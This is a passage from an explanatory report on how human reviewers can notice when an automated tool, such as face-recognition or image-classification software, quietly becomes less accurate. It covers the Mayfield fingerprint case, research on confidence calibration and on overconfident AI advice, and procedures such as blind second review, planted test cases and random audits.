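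The US Justice Department's Inspector General published *A Review of the FBI's Handling of the Brandon Mayfield Case* in 2006. The review considered the unusual similarity between the two men's prints a critical cause of the error. That similarity was partly a result of the search, which had looked through the prints of more than 47 million people for the closest ones. The software had not malfunctioned, but as with a face search, a likeness found this way is much weaker evidence.

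The review also found that examiners had reasoned backwards from Mayfield's print. After finding about ten points of real similarity, they began to see further details in the blurry crime-scene print that they had first noticed in his clear one. They also explained away differences that should have made them doubt the match. Howard and colleagues' volunteers apparently saw the faces as well as before and only lowered their standard for a match, whereas the candidate print changed what the FBI's examiners saw in the evidence.

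The later opinions were also not independent of the first. The second examiner knew what the first had concluded. According to the Inspector General, the examiners did not know that Mayfield was a Muslim when they made the identification, but his religion and his legal work for a convicted terrorist probably made them slower to reconsider it. The Spanish examiners, who had no stake in the FBI's conclusion, disagreed with it within weeks.

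### Does expertise help with a failing tool?

The specialists in White and colleagues' study were better at catching individual errors. Whether experts are also better at noticing a decline is still mostly inference, because neither that study nor Ng's varied the software's reliability for professionals.

In principle, people who are better at comparing images should notice a tool's decline sooner. Suppose the tool's accuracy falls from 95% to 85% and nobody tells its reviewers the right answers. A reviewer who is right 65% of the time when working alone would agree with the tool 3 percentage points less often, while an examiner who is right 95% of the time would agree with it 9 points less often. If both kept perfect records, the reviewer would need about 3,600 cases to detect the decline by the 1,000 to 1 standard used earlier, and the examiner would need about 180.

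These figures again assume that she forms her own opinion of every case and that her errors are independent of the software's. The Mayfield case shows how their errors can coincide, because the print the software ranked highly was also the kind that would fool an expert.

The reason for the decline matters too. If the tool gets worse because the images do, the examiner's own accuracy may fall to about 50%, as it did for Norell and colleagues' experts, and she can't judge the tool by how often she agrees with it. Her caution about poor images protects her instead, and it requires no knowledge of the software. But she can't see from a sharp photograph that the gallery has grown fivefold since last year, or that an update has introduced new errors. Her training helps her reject some of the extra lookalikes these changes produce, but she will still underestimate how many she receives unless someone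 keeps count.

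## Do confidence scores and accuracy figures make reviewers more careful?

A tool's screen could supply some of the information about reliability that reviewers can't gather for themselves. Developers can display four kinds of message, and each would reveal a decline only under certain conditions:

| Message | Example | When it would reveal a decline |
|---|---|---|
| An overall accuracy figure | "Correct in 95% of cases" | Somebody measures the accuracy again and updates the figure |
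| A score for each case | "Confidence: 90%" | The scores fall as the tool gets worse |
| Uncertainty in words | "This is probably the same man" | The wording becomes more hesitant as the tool gets worse |
| A warning about conditions | "These images are poorer than those used in testing" | A person or a monitoring program detects the change |

### An accuracy figure that is out of date

In *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions*, Barragan, Howard and colleagues (2022) roughly recreated the situation where a tool's accuracy has dropped but its screen still displays the old figure. They showed 334 volunteers twelve pairs of faces, with a mask digitally added to one face in each pair. Each pair came with a label, "same person" or "different people", and a reminder that the algorithm was right 65% of the time (for one group) or 95% (for the other). The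 labels were actually random, so they were right half the time.

The group that saw the 95% accuracy figure and the group that saw 65% both judged a little over two thirds of the pairs correctly, so the lower figure did not help people tell good labels from bad ones. The figures may have changed how much people relied on the labels overall. In an earlier study without any accuracy figure, volunteers' cut-off for a match, c, moved by 0.45 when they read "same person" instead of "different people". It moved by 0.25 in the 95% group and by 0.16 in the 65% group, and the difference between those two groups could be due to chance. Even the 95% figure may have made people more careful, perhaps by reminding them that the algorithm makes mistakes, though this comparison is between two separate studies.

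People also responded to the figures much less than they should have if they believed them. The volunteers' d′ was about 1, so by the formula for the best cut-off, their cut-off should move by about 5.9 when labels are right 95% of the time and 1.2 when labels are right 65% of the time. An honest announcement that a tool's accuracy had fallen from 95% to 65% should therefore reduce its influence by about four fifths. In this experiment, the influence differed by about a third.

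The volunteers never learned the right answers, but the share who said they would trust the algorithm fell from 69% before the task to 53% in the 95% group and 45% in the 65% group. They had presumably noticed labels that contradicted their own judgement. Yet when Barragan and colleagues asked them to estimate the algorithm's accuracy, their estimates were generally in line with the figure on the screen. An old accuracy figure can therefore discourage reviewers who doubt a tool from concluding that it has become less accurate.

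### What calibrated confidence means

A score for each case could be more useful than an overall figure, because it might show which outputs are doubtful. But scores that are calibrated, so that 90% of the outputs marked 90% prove correct, may not stay so. The table shows 1,000 outputs from an invented tool before and after a change in conditions, such as a switch to poorer cameras:

| Stated confidence | Outputs | Correct before the change | Correct after the change |
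|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 200 | 120 (60%) | 90 (45%) |
| 75% | 300 | 225 (75%) | 165 (55%) |
| 90% | 500 | 450 (90%) | 350 (70%) |

The tool's accuracy falls from 79.5% to 60.5%, while its average stated confidence stays at 79.5%. Researchers often measure this mismatch with the expected calibration error, which is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy, weighted by the number of outputs at each confidence level. Here it rises from 0 to 19 percentage points.

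If a reviewer working alone would be right in 80% of the cases marked 90%, and she can't tell which outputs are wrong, she should follow these outputs before the change and ignore them after it. But she sees nothing on her screen that would give her a reason to switch. Someone who checked a random sample of the outputs marked 90% could find the problem after about 45 cases, using the earlier standard of 1,000 to 1.

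Calibration can break even if the software reads each image as well as before. Suppose half of a unit's first candidates are the right person, and the evidence in one case is nine times as likely to arise with a right candidate as with a wrong one. The chance that this candidate is right is 90%. If the unit then begins to search for people who are seldom in the gallery, so that only 21% of first candidates are right, the same evidence gives a chance of 70%. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) describes the correction for such a change, which uses log-odds (the logarithm of the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong):

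new log-odds = old log-odds + ln(new base odds / old base odds)

In the example, the old log-odds are ln 9, or 2.20. The base odds fall from 1 to 0.26, which subtracts 1.35 and leaves 0.85, a probability of 70%. In the guide's worked example, a changed base rate reduces accuracy only modestly but raises the calibration error from 0.01 to 0.15. The correction is easy to apply, but it requires the new base rate, which a unit that rarely learns how its cases ended doesn't know.

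### Confidence can stay high while accuracy falls

According to *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (2026), Ovadia and colleagues showed in 2019 that the calibration of neural networks deteriorates when the data change, even where the networks keep some of their accuracy. Reviewers therefore can't count on confidence scores to expose a decline, because the same change can degrade both the outputs and the scores.

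How badly the scores fail depends on what has changed. Su, Julbe i Juanola and Hu (2026), in *Subtype Robustness Is Not Just Accuracy*, trained image classifiers on some subtypes of broad categories and tested them on others. A classifier might learn "vehicle" from aeroplanes and cars and then have to classify a ship. On one large set of photographs, a widely used type of network was right 91% of the time for familiar subtypes and 61% for unfamiliar ones, while its average confidence fell from 93% to 82%. A manager who tracked average confidence would have seen that something was wrong, but the drop was only about a third as large as the loss of accuracy.

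They also blurred and otherwise corrupted photographs of familiar subtypes until accuracy had fallen as much as it had on unfamiliar subtypes. Average confidence fell by 17 points on the corrupted photographs and by 10 on the unfamiliar subtypes. If face-matching software behaves similarly, confidence scores would give more warning when cameras get worse than when police begin to search for people unlike those in the training data. Reviewers need the warning more in the second case, because they can see for themselves when a picture is blurred.

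Developers can recalibrate a model by adjusting its scores to match its accuracy on a sample of cases. When Su and colleagues did this using familiar subtypes, the gap between scores and accuracy on unfamiliar subtypes narrowed but did not close. The scores had also become worse at ranking right answers above wrong ones, and rescaling the scores can't correct their order.

Newer models don't all fit this pattern. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) found that three recent image models were underconfident in normal conditions. As the images got worse, accuracy fell faster than confidence, which brought the two closer together and improved calibration. This improvement is partly luck, since the initial underconfidence offset the faster fall in accuracy, but a reviewer would still be better off with these models than with older ones that start out overconfident. The advantage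 of newer models did not carry over reliably to medical images. Differences in training may explain some of the disagreement with Su and colleagues, whose main models were trained from scratch. When they started from a network already trained on a large set of images, the overconfidence shrank but did not disappear.

Hekler and colleagues also found that recalibration can make a model's confidence scores less reliable on degraded images. One standard method reduced a model's calibration error from 9.4 to 1.6 points on ordinary images. But on the most heavily corrupted images, recalibrating another model left its error 3.4 points higher than it would have been otherwise. Recalibration had removed the underconfidence that would have offset the model's drop in accuracy.

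### Why a "93% match" is not a 93% chance

The "93% match" that linked Robert Dillon to a crime in Jacksonville Beach was a similarity score, and a developer can change such a score without changing the comparison itself. In *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches*, Mueller, Hancock and colleagues (2024) used software that gave scores from −0.1 to 1 and reported a match above 0.3. For their participants' convenience, they stretched the scale so that the threshold became 0.5, which turned a score of 0.65 into 0.75. The software made no mistakes on their photographs, so every pair with a displayed score above 0.5 was a true match. Based on that record, the probability of a match would have been close to 100% for any of these pairs, even one shown as 0.75.

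A likelihood ratio would describe the evidence better. It is the probability of a result if two pictures show the same person, divided by its probability if they show different people. Suppose, with invented figures, that 80% of comparisons between pictures of the same person score 93 or more, and that 1 in 100,000 comparisons between strangers do. The likelihood ratio is 0.8 / 0.00001 = 80,000. To get the odds that a particular candidate is the culprit, we multiply this by the odds before the comparison:

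odds after = odds before × likelihood ratio

The odds before depend on how many people the software searched. The table assumes a 50% chance that the culprit is in the gallery, and compares a company's 1,000 staff with 38.5 million faces, the number of images in Florida's system in 2022:

| | 1,000 faces | 38.5 million faces |
|---|---|---|
| Odds before the comparison | 1 to 2,000 | 1 to 77 million |
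| Likelihood ratio | 80,000 | 80,000 |
| Odds after the comparison | 40 to 1 | 1 to 960 |
| Chance that this person is the culprit | 98% | 0.1% |

In the larger gallery, about 385 strangers would score 93 or more. The highest scorer is more likely than the others to be the culprit, but "93%" alone doesn't show how much more likely.

An expert using a likelihood ratio would report that such a score is 80,000 times as likely for two pictures of one person as for pictures of two strangers. The detective would then have to weigh this against the other evidence, such as the suspect living 300 miles away. A detective might mistake 80,000 to 1 for the odds of guilt, which would be worse than misreading 93%. The ratio can also go out of date. If an analyst measured it with sharp photographs, it doesn't apply to a phone picture of a screen, because poor images change how often both true matches and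 strangers reach a given score.

### Do people use scores to tell good advice from bad?

Mueller and colleagues compared similarity scores from face-matching software with plain yes-or-no answers. They asked people in London to judge 160 pairs of faces, 16 of which showed different people. Participants rated each pair from "definitely different" to "definitely same", saw the software's result and rated the pair again. In one experiment, 54 people saw the score, and in another, 56 people saw only "match" or "mismatch". Both groups knew that the software had been over 99.9% accurate in earlier tests.

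The software's help improved d′ about equally whether people saw scores or only yes-or-no answers. Those who saw only yes-or-no answers were more inclined to answer "match", so they made more mistakes when the faces belonged to different people. People who saw scores changed their confidence ratings a lot when a score was far from the threshold and little when it was close, while the yes-or-no group changed theirs about equally for clear and borderline pairs. People were therefore using the scores to judge how strong each piece of advice was.

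But this software never gave bad advice, so the experiment can't show whether scores help people reject errors. The advice that people treated cautiously on borderline pairs was correct. No one reached 100% accuracy, although anyone could have done so by copying the software. Mueller and colleagues also ran the two versions as consecutive experiments instead of assigning people to them at random. Carragher and Hancock had earlier found no benefit from adding scores to yes-or-no answers, although their participants could not express degrees of confidence.

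If reviewers do treat scores near the threshold with more caution, their response to a declining tool would depend on why it was declining. Blur lowers the scores of true matches, so reviewers would rightly become less sure as the images got worse. A larger gallery contains closer lookalikes, so the strangers at the top of the list would have higher scores than before, and reviewers who relied on those scores would become more confident in wrong candidates.

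Stewart and Kukucka tested a worse case, in which the scores carried no information. In *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* (2025), they gave 149 people a picture of an armed robber and three candidates, all presumably innocent. Each candidate received a "biometric confidence score" at random:

| Random score | Average similarity rating (1 to 7) | Share of those who picked a candidate |
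|---|---|---|
| 98 | 4.2 | 34.5% |
| 90 | 3.6 | 31.8% |
| 84 | 3.2 | 33.6% |

People thought a face looked more like the robber's when it had a higher score, but they were not measurably more likely to identify that man as the robber. Only 110 people picked a candidate, so the true share choosing the top-scored face could be as high as 43%, and a moderate effect on decisions remains possible. All three scores were high, which may be why about three quarters of participants picked somebody when the right answer was "none of them".

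In a second task, Stewart and Kukucka paired candidates with random biographical details. Of the participants who picked somebody, 51% chose the man who had supposedly committed similar crimes. This detail influenced decisions more than the scores did, though the two tasks used different faces. Most participants failed an attention check, so they may have overlooked some of the information. In real cases, a score may matter even if it only biases the reviewer's impression of how alike the faces look, because a detective may then cite the likeness as separate evidence. Stewart and Kukucka suggest hiding scores until the reviewer has recorded a first judgement.

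### Learning that a tool is too sure of itself

An AI that is right 70% of the time but reports 80% confidence looks just like a calibrated tool that has quietly lost ten points of accuracy. Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, asked 126 people to work out which of three cities a photograph showed. Participants answered, saw an AI's suggestion with a confidence percentage, and answered again. The AI was always right 70% of the time, but its average confidence differed between groups:

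| Average stated confidence | How often people adopted the advice | Gain in accuracy | Share who noticed that the confidence was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | 6.5 points | 29% |
| 70% | 57% | 11.9 points | – |
| 80% | 70% | 7.2 points | 26% |

Only about a quarter of the people who used the overconfident AI noticed that it was overconfident. The group as a whole trusted it about as much as others trusted the calibrated AI, and followed its wrong advice more often.

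Li and colleagues then told another 126 people whether their AI was overconfident, underconfident or well calibrated, and gave them the right answer after each practice task. This time, 74% of those with the overconfident AI recognised the problem, and they followed less of its wrong advice. But they also rejected more of its correct advice, so they did no better overall. Ideally, they would have read "80%" as "70%", but they seem to have concluded that the AI was less accurate, even though only its confidence scores were wrong.

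With enough practice, people can learn to correct for an AI's inflated confidence. In *Learning to Trust* (Li and Steyvers, 2026), 200 people each judged 50 times whether an AI was right, using only its stated confidence. They thought they were checking which colour of moving dots was more numerous, but the numbers were equal, so looking harder could not help. After each judgement, they were told whether the AI had been right. With an overconfident AI, their accuracy rose from 55% in the first ten trials to 87% in the last ten, about the same as with a calibrated one. According to the paper's model of these judgements, people at first took a stated confidence of 50% to mean about a 65% chance of being right, but by the end, those with the overconfident AI took it to mean about 13%.

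The task was unusually easy to learn. A perfect observer could have reached 97% accuracy from the confidence figures alone, and real tools rarely separate right from wrong answers so cleanly. People also did much worse when high confidence meant that the AI was probably wrong, and 44% of that group never properly learned the pattern. Li and Steyvers expect learning to be harder when people find out late, or never, whether the AI was right, as happens in much police and medical work.

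Confident mistakes can damage trust for a long time when people find out about them. In Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues' *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (2023), people bet up to 10 cents on whether a simulated AI had answered a question correctly, and then learned the result. One group saw 60 answers with sensible confidence figures and bet 7 cents on average. Another group, for whom five of the early answers were wrong despite confidence of 70% to 100%, bet 5 cents on average.

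A further experiment varied the number of confident errors. One error had no clear effect, but people who had seen five still bet less in the last 20 rounds than people who had seen none (5.3 cents compared with 6.8). By then their judgement of the AI's answers had recovered almost to the others' level (90% correct compared with 92%), but they remained less willing to bet on it. Correct answers with low confidence also reduced trust, but less. People would probably react less strongly to a real decline than to five glaring errors in a row, with immediate feedback and money at stake.

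Overstating a tool's confidence can even help its users while the tool works well. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) describes a 2022 study in which overstated confidence improved people's final accuracy by encouraging them to follow the AI's advice. Dhuliawala and colleagues attribute a similar finding to Vodrahalli and colleagues, who did not examine effects over time. But if a developer exaggerates confidence to overcome people's reluctance to follow the tool, the exaggeration will also encourage them to follow it after it has got worse.

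### Confidence in language models

The confidence figures that language models give when asked are often too high. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) tested eleven models released in 2024 and 2025. Their stated confidence averaged 88%, but they were right 79% of the time. Their confidence was too high mainly on hard questions and too low on many easy ones.

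Michael and colleagues varied difficulty without changing the subject by asking models to predict a person's age at death from their sex and an age they had already reached. The models also stated how likely their guess was to fall within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. For the one-year range, average confidence was 34%, but the true chance was 10%. If a model's users began to ask harder questions, its stated confidence would therefore fall somewhat, but by less than its accuracy. Models built to reason at length did much better on this test, with an average calibration error of 3.7 points, compared with 15.0 for ordinary chat models.

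More capable models can still badly misjudge their own abilities on new problems. In August 2026, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose open conjectures in geometric analysis that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of resolving (*Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*). On the 87 suitable problems, it gave itself an average chance of 62% but solved only 10%. Letting the model choose the problems probably widened the gap, since it would tend to pick those whose difficulty it had underestimated.

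Its estimates were far too high, but they still helped to show which problems it was more likely to solve. It solved 4 of the 17 problems to which it gave a chance of at least 75%, compared with 5 of the other 70. A mathematician could have used the estimates to decide which problems to try first. Similarly, a reviewer with little time could check the least confident outputs first, as long as those outputs are still the most likely to be wrong after conditions change. This ranking became less reliable for Su and colleagues' image classifiers.

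*ConfidenceBench* (2026) tested 15 leading models on 200 questions and found that the most accurate was not the best calibrated. Even perfectly calibrated scores may not help a reviewer find errors. If a model is right 75% of the time and always reports 75% confidence, its scores are perfectly calibrated but don't help a reviewer choose which answers to check. In a less extreme example from *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026), a well-calibrated model is wrong 25% of the time. Discarding its least confident answers until only 5% of the rest are wrong would also discard more than half of its correct answers.

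### Doubt in words

Language models mostly express doubt in phrases such as "I'm fairly sure" or "this may be wrong". According to *U-Lens* (2026), earlier research found that such phrases can affect people's trust, reliance on the model and performance. The phrases feel natural to readers, but each covers a range of probabilities. If a model writes "probably" for any probability between 60% and 90%, its accuracy on those answers could fall from 88% to 65% and "probably" would still be correct.

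Models also tend to sound surer than they should. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) links this partly to training on people's preferences, because people prefer answers that sound certain. It also cites evidence that people trusted a model more when it expressed moderate uncertainty, which would be a problem if the model were no more likely to be wrong when it expressed doubt.

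A model's prose may not convey its internal confidence, even when that confidence is informative. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), people read models' ordinary explanations and estimated how likely each answer was to be right. Their estimates were much less well calibrated than the models' internal confidence, and on multiple-choice questions they generally overestimated the models' accuracy. Sources may help people find wrong answers, but citations can also raise trust when they support an answer poorly, according to experiments cited in *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026).

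It isn't clear whether numbers work better than written explanations. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) compared them on two kinds of reasoning problem. People recovered from the AI's errors most often with predicted probabilities on one kind, though the differences could be due to chance. Written explanations worked best on the other, which consisted of questions from the American law school admission test. A reader can check the reasoning on these questions step by step, so an explanation may expose an error that a percentage would not.

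### Warnings that conditions have changed

A warning that conditions have changed addresses quiet degradation most directly. Software can trigger one by comparing new inputs with the training data and flagging those that are unfamiliar. In Su and colleagues' tests, standard methods recognised unfamiliar subtypes only weakly, because a picture of a ship does not stand out as unusual even when the model was trained only on aeroplanes and cars. A monitor that misses many changes could do harm if reviewers took the lack of a warning to mean that the tool was still working well.

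There is little evidence on how reviewers respond to such warnings. The closest experiment is Estévez-Almenzar and colleagues' test of the "machine B" notice. The notice had little apparent effect, but it didn't reveal that the new machine was worse. A more specific message might work better, such as one that gives the new error rate and the kind of case most affected.

Some changes don't need to be detected because people make them deliberately. Those who expand a gallery, lower a threshold or install an update know when they did it and can tell the reviewers. An analyst who hears that her gallery has grown fivefold can be more sceptical of a close likeness from her first search of the larger gallery.

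## Which procedures make human review respond to a failing tool?

Often nobody knows that a tool has changed, so nobody can warn its reviewers. An organisation can still arrange their work so that they catch more wrong outputs, or so that somebody notices when wrong outputs become more common. Many procedures that help reviewers catch wrong outputs help somebody notice an increase only if someone counts the reviewers' decisions.

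### Judging before seeing the tool's answer

A reviewer can record her own answer before she sees the tool's. If she has already written "different people", she has to change her mind to accept a false match, rather than just agree with the tool.

People still change their minds readily after judging a case alone, though. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, readers interpreted X-ray images alone and then saw an AI's verdict and a heat map. Their accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 points when it was wrong (9.6 points among students). In Pesapane and colleagues' study, radiologists also judged first but still abandoned a correct answer in about a third of cases.

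*From Tool to Teammate*, a randomised trial, compared showing clinicians the AI's opinion before or after they made their own judgement. Those who saw it first scored 85% on diagnostic cases, those who saw it second scored 82%, and those without the AI scored 75%. The difference between the first two groups could be due to chance. On the final diagnosis and the next steps, the group that saw the AI first did about 9% better than the group that saw it second, which is unlikely to be due to chance. The AI alone scored 87%, so people gained by following it. A trial with such a good tool will favour whichever order makes people follow it more, so it can't show which order would protect patients once the tool got worse.

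A better argument for having clinicians judge a case before they see the AI's result is that it leaves a record of their initial decision. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* recommends that hospitals log the clinician's first decision, the AI's result and the final decision, and look for cases where the clinician switched from a right decision to a wrong one. *Smart Lies and Sharp Eyes*, a review of AI in cancer pathology, also favours an independent first reading and a log of every case in which the pathologist overrides the software.

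A unit can use such a log to measure how often the reviewer and the tool agree when neither has influenced the other, even before anyone knows the right answers. By the earlier calculation, if the reviewer is right 75% of the time, detecting a fall in the tool's accuracy from 95% to 85% this way takes about 1,100 cases, or 11 days at 100 outputs a day. The method fails if the reviewer and the tool make the same mistakes. Judging every case from scratch also uses up much of the time the tool was supposed to save. The unit could ask for a first judgement on only a random tenth of cases, but detecting the fall would then take 110 days.

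### Releasing information in stages

Linear sequential unmasking applies the same idea to everything else the reviewer might see. As described in *The effects of contextual bias on face recognition decisions* (Curley, Breese and colleagues, 2025), an examiner studies the crime-scene evidence and writes down its features before seeing the suspect's print or photograph. She then documents any change to her notes. According to *Biased and Biasing*, the FBI laboratory began using a linear approach more, partly in response to the examiners' backward reasoning in the Mayfield case.

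In *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, Stewart and Kukucka adapt the method to face searches. Their most cautious version removes criminal records and similarity scores from the screen and shuffles the candidates. Their milder version only delays the scores and keeps a record of any change the reviewer later makes to her decision. They would also show her the candidates one at a time and remind her that the culprit may not be among them.

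Good evidence shows that extra information can sway examiners. Stewart and Kukucka cite a 2006 experiment by Dror and Charlton in which fingerprint examiners changed 17% of their own earlier judgements after hearing that the suspect had confessed or had an alibi. It is less clear that showing people information in a better order solves the problem. *Bias is persistent* (Oberlader and Verschuere, 2025) found that it did not protect people from bias when they assessed the risk posed by offenders. Kukucka and Quigley-McBride questioned the study's validity. Oberlader and Verschuere's reply, *Challenges and future directions in studying sequencing as a debiasing strategy*, still calls the wider method promising and describes their experiment as an initial test of one part of it. Risk assessors also weigh a whole file, so the result may not carry over to people who compare two pictures.

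Shuffling the candidates slows the review. If the software usually ranks the right person first, a reviewer who knows the order can often find him in one comparison. With fifty shuffled faces, she needs about 25 comparisons on average. But she no longer relies on a ranking that may have got worse since she learned to trust it.

Hiding the ranking from reviewers can also reveal a decline. The unit can record where the software ranked each face that reviewers chose without knowing the order. If reviewers used to choose its first candidate nine times in ten and now do so seven times in ten, something has changed, perhaps the software, the pictures or the reviewers, and a supervisor would know to investigate.

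### A second reviewer who does not know the first answer

Suppose each reviewer wrongly accepts 20% of false matches, and a unit acts on a match only when two reviewers accept it. If their mistakes are independent, 4% of false matches get through. If the second reviewer knows the first one's answer and simply adopts it half the time, 12% get through.

Curley and colleagues tested how much another person's verdict affects people who compare faces. Their 195 participants watched 36 short videos of someone walking down a corridor and judged after each whether a photograph showed the same person. Before some judgements, they read that someone with an exceptional ability to recognise faces had or hadn't found a match. When the photograph did show the same person, participants were more accurate, more confident and faster if they had read that there was a match. Participants with a better memory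 for faces were no less influenced. Accuracy improved when the verdict they read was correct, but a second reviewer who agrees because of the first reviewer's verdict raises confidence without adding evidence.

Blind review still allows discussion, because two reviewers can record separate answers first and talk afterwards. Curley and colleagues also cite experiments by Dowsett and Burton in which pairs of people matched faces better than individuals did.

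The first reader can also be an AI. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* used scans of 220 women, 95 of whom had cancer. Four radiologists acted as second readers, after either an AI or another radiologist. The odds that they overturned a wrong first opinion were about twice as high when it came from the AI. This is encouraging, though the AI's mistakes may have been easier to see. But in a population where 0.6% of women have cancer, the procedure would recall 20.8% of women for further tests with the AI as first reader, compared with 16.8% with a radiologist.

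A unit with two blind reviewers can detect a decline by counting the outputs that both reject. Suppose that each accepts 90% of true matches and, as before, 20% of false ones. Both reject 1% of true matches and 64% of false ones. If the tool's error rate rises from 5% to 15%, the share of outputs that both reject rises from about 4% to 10%, and around 190 cases are enough to detect the change at odds of 1,000 to 1. Close lookalikes will often fool both reviewers, so the real signal would be weaker. The procedure also doubles the work, and if both reviewers must accept a match, the unit loses 19% of true matches instead of 10%.

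### Training with a tool that fails

People may check an aid more carefully if they have seen it fail. In 2008, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey tested this with 24 people who supervised a simulated industrial process using an aid that diagnosed faults. Some had seen the aid give wrong diagnoses during training, while the others had only been told that it could. Those who had seen failures later looked up more of the information they needed to verify a diagnosis, but still less than they should have.

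The kind of failure people see in training seems to matter. In a 2016 study by Sauer, Chavaillaz and Wastell, 45 people trained with an aid that either worked perfectly, missed faults or misdiagnosed them. In a test session a week later, all of them encountered both kinds of failure. People who had trained with the aid that missed faults were very likely to follow a wrong diagnosis. Training had created differences in trust, but these disappeared during the test session. Trainers can only show failures they already know about, and a tool that degrades may begin to fail in new ways.

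White and colleagues reviewed 12 published studies and found that training in face comparison produced no overall improvement, according to Curley and colleagues. Many users don't receive even this training. Stewart and Kukucka cite US government figures showing that untrained staff at seven federal agencies had run nearly 60,000 face searches.

A training course can't cover changes in a reviewer's tool that happen after the course ends. Trainers could partly make up for this by repeating the exercise every few months with the tool's latest mistakes, but someone would have to find those mistakes first.

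### Planted cases

Airports have long tested baggage screeners with software that adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a passenger's bag. A screener who sees something suspicious presses a button and learns at once whether the threat was planted. European Union rules require more training for screeners who detect too few of the planted threats.

Planting threats makes targets less rare, which should help screeners notice them, and lets airports score each screener's performance. In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues checked how far airports can trust these scores, using about 1.2 million planted images shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. About 2.9% of images contained a planted threat.

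Each screener had to see roughly 100 planted images in six months before about 70% of the variation in scores reflected real differences between screeners rather than chance. Towards the end of the study, most screeners were finding over 90% of the planted threats, so their scores differed less and the number of images needed rose to 189. An airport would need several hundred images per screener for scores precise enough to justify penalties.

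Buser and colleagues also analyzed 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through security. Screeners found 79% of the items. Their odds of finding an item were almost 50% higher for each standard deviation in their score on planted images. However, the planted images were easier to detect than the real items, and earlier research found that about a third of them looked unrealistic. Buser and colleagues therefore advise airports to replace easy images and continue the covert tests.

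Police could do something similar with face searches. Stewart and Kukucka suggest adding faces to the candidate list of people who can't be guilty, such as lookalikes who died before the crime. Normally, every face on the list belongs to a possible suspect, so nobody can immediately tell that a choice is wrong. If a reviewer picks one of the added faces, she has certainly made a mistake, and her supervisor learns of it the same day.

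Planted cases measure how well reviewers catch errors, but not how often the tool makes them. Suppose reviewers catch 90% of wrong outputs, planted or real, and the tool's errors rise from 5 to 15 per 100 outputs. The reviewers' score on planted cases stays at 90%, but the real errors they miss rise from 0.5 to 1.5 per 100 outputs.

To test the tool, the unit has to plant searches instead of answers. It can submit new photographs of people it knows are in the gallery and people it knows are not, and record the results. Repeating a fixed set of these searches every week would expose a faulty update, a looser threshold or the effect of a larger gallery. It wouldn't expose a change in the pictures officers submit, because the test pictures would stay the same. To detect that, somebody would have to keep replacing the test pictures with ones like those in current cases.

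### Intervening when trust runs high

A tool could also adapt to how much the reviewer trusts it. In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) gave people 30 problems each. Members of the public answered school science questions, and doctors diagnosed patients from lists of symptoms. Participants answered each problem, saw a simulated AI's answer with a confidence figure, and answered again. They then learned the right answer and rated their trust in the AI out of ten. Doctors accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high, compared with 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low, compared with 40% otherwise.

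In an experiment by Srinivasan and Thomason, the AI added one or two reasons why its answer might be wrong whenever trust was above 8. They measured inappropriate reliance by adding the rate at which people followed wrong advice to the rate at which they rejected correct advice, counting only cases where people had first disagreed with the AI. At moments of high trust, these counter-explanations reduced inappropriate reliance by 19% to 36% and improved final accuracy by 8% to 20%. A ten-second pause before the final answer also helped. The study's largest reduction, 38%, came when the AI gave reasons for its answer while trust was below 5.

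The counter-explanations were less useful when people saw them every time. In that condition, with an overconfident AI, people whose trust was high did worse than people who never saw any. This is a problem when a tool degrades quietly, because the trust of reviewers who don't learn which answers were right may stay high, and they would then see counter-explanations in nearly every case.

Supporting explanations carry a different risk: when a reviewer has rightly lost trust in a failing tool, the software would respond by showing reasons to accept its answers. In the experiments, such explanations helped most with the overconfident AI, which was right 64% of the time, about as often as people working without it (67%). Srinivasan and Thomason did not test a tool much worse than its users.

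The software also needs a measure of how much the reviewer trusts it. In the experiments, people reported their trust after every problem. When Srinivasan and Thomason tried to infer trust from people's earlier interactions with the AI, none of their methods reliably identified when trust was high or low. Even an accurate measure of trust wouldn't show that the tool had got worse, since high trust may be justified. These interventions can help a reviewer catch a wrong answer, but someone else still has to discover that wrong answers have become more common.

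### Auditing a random sample

An organisation can detect a decline by checking a random sample of the tool's outputs against the correct answers. The sample should include outputs that reviewers rejected, because otherwise the result reflects the reviewers' accuracy as well as the tool's. Auditors should also reach their answers without seeing the tool's.

Take a tool that produces 100 outputs a day, of which an auditor checks 5. If its error rate rises from 5% to 15%, the earlier formula gives about 98 checked cases before the evidence favours a decline by 1,000 to 1. The delay is therefore

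98 / 5 ≈ 20 days

In those 20 days the tool makes about 300 errors instead of 100. If reviewers catch half of them, they let through 100 more than they would have before the decline. If the auditor checked 20 outputs a day, she would shorten the delay to 5 days and reduce the extra errors to about 25, but she would do four times as much work even on days when the tool is working normally.

A supervisor can apply a simpler rule without a computer. She plots the number of errors among the 25 outputs audited in each five-day week, and stops the tool when the number reaches a limit:

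| Errors in a week that stop the tool | False alarms while the error rate is 5% | Average wait after it rises to 15% |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | One every 8 weeks | 1.3 weeks |
| 4 | One every 29 weeks | 1.9 weeks |
| 5 | One every 139 weeks | 3.1 weeks |

The right limit depends on how much harm false alarms and the tool's errors each cause. A unit could also use two limits, so that four errors in a week trigger a larger audit and five lead to suspension of the tool. The unit needs a way to do the work while the tool is suspended, or staff will be reluctant to suspend it.

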